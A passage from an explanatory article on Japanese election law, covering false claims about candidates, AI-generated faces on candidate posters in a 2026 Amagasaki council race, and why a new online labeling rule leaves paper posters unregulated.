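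Posts in the same race also falsely claimed, without relying on AI, that Denny Tamaki had decided to move a US base to Henoko. The JFC pointed out that he was not in parliament when the cabinet approved the move in 1999, and that he opposed later decisions to go ahead. From March 2027, posting such a claim about a candidate will breach the duty on false information, but the labeling rule will not apply.

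### Amagasaki, November 2026

On 15 November, 12 candidates ran for one vacant seat on the city council of Amagasaki, in Hyogo Prefecture. At least four used posters with faces that appeared to be AI-generated, according to News On Japan's *AI-Generated Election Posters Spark Controversy in Japan*. Some showed men with tattooed arms, and others distinguished older men beside simple slogans. Officials confirmed that the man on Hiroyoshi Hara's poster was not Hara, and one who had met him said the two looked completely different.

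These fakes were unusual because the candidates' own posters misrepresented them. All four candidates were connected to Hikoharu Konishi, a former prefectural assembly member who has run in many local elections. He or his secretary had submitted their registrations. When officials asked that the candidates come in person or send copies of identification, Konishi replied that he found the exchanges unpleasant. Reporters could not find the four or reach them by phone.

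The city's election commission had no legal grounds to remove the posters. The rules on posters had become stricter in 2025, after people used the official boards in the 2024 Tokyo race for unrelated and indecent material. According to Shinagawa Ward's summary of the amendments, a candidate's name must be easy to see, and the poster must not damage anyone's reputation, offend public decency or advertise a product. Commercial advertising can bring a fine of up to one million yen. The rules do not require a picture of the candidate. An Amagasaki official said that freedom of expression prevented the commission from ordering the removal of a poster for having a misleading image.

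Money may have been a motive, though this is speculation. Public funds cover poster production for candidates who meet certain conditions, up to about 610,000 yen each in Amagasaki, so four candidates could have claimed at most about 2.4 million yen. It is unclear whether any of them claimed or received anything.

The July law would not have helped the commission, because its labeling rule applies only to material distributed online. A candidate in the spring 2027 local elections can still put an AI-generated face on a paper poster without saying so. Posting the same picture on X as campaign material would require a label if it looked like a photograph. Ordinary retouching should remain exempt as a minor change. Ono Planning Office, which has produced posters for more than 1,000 campaigns, showed reporters how it uses AI to remove the reflection of a ceiling light from a real candidate's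 glasses.
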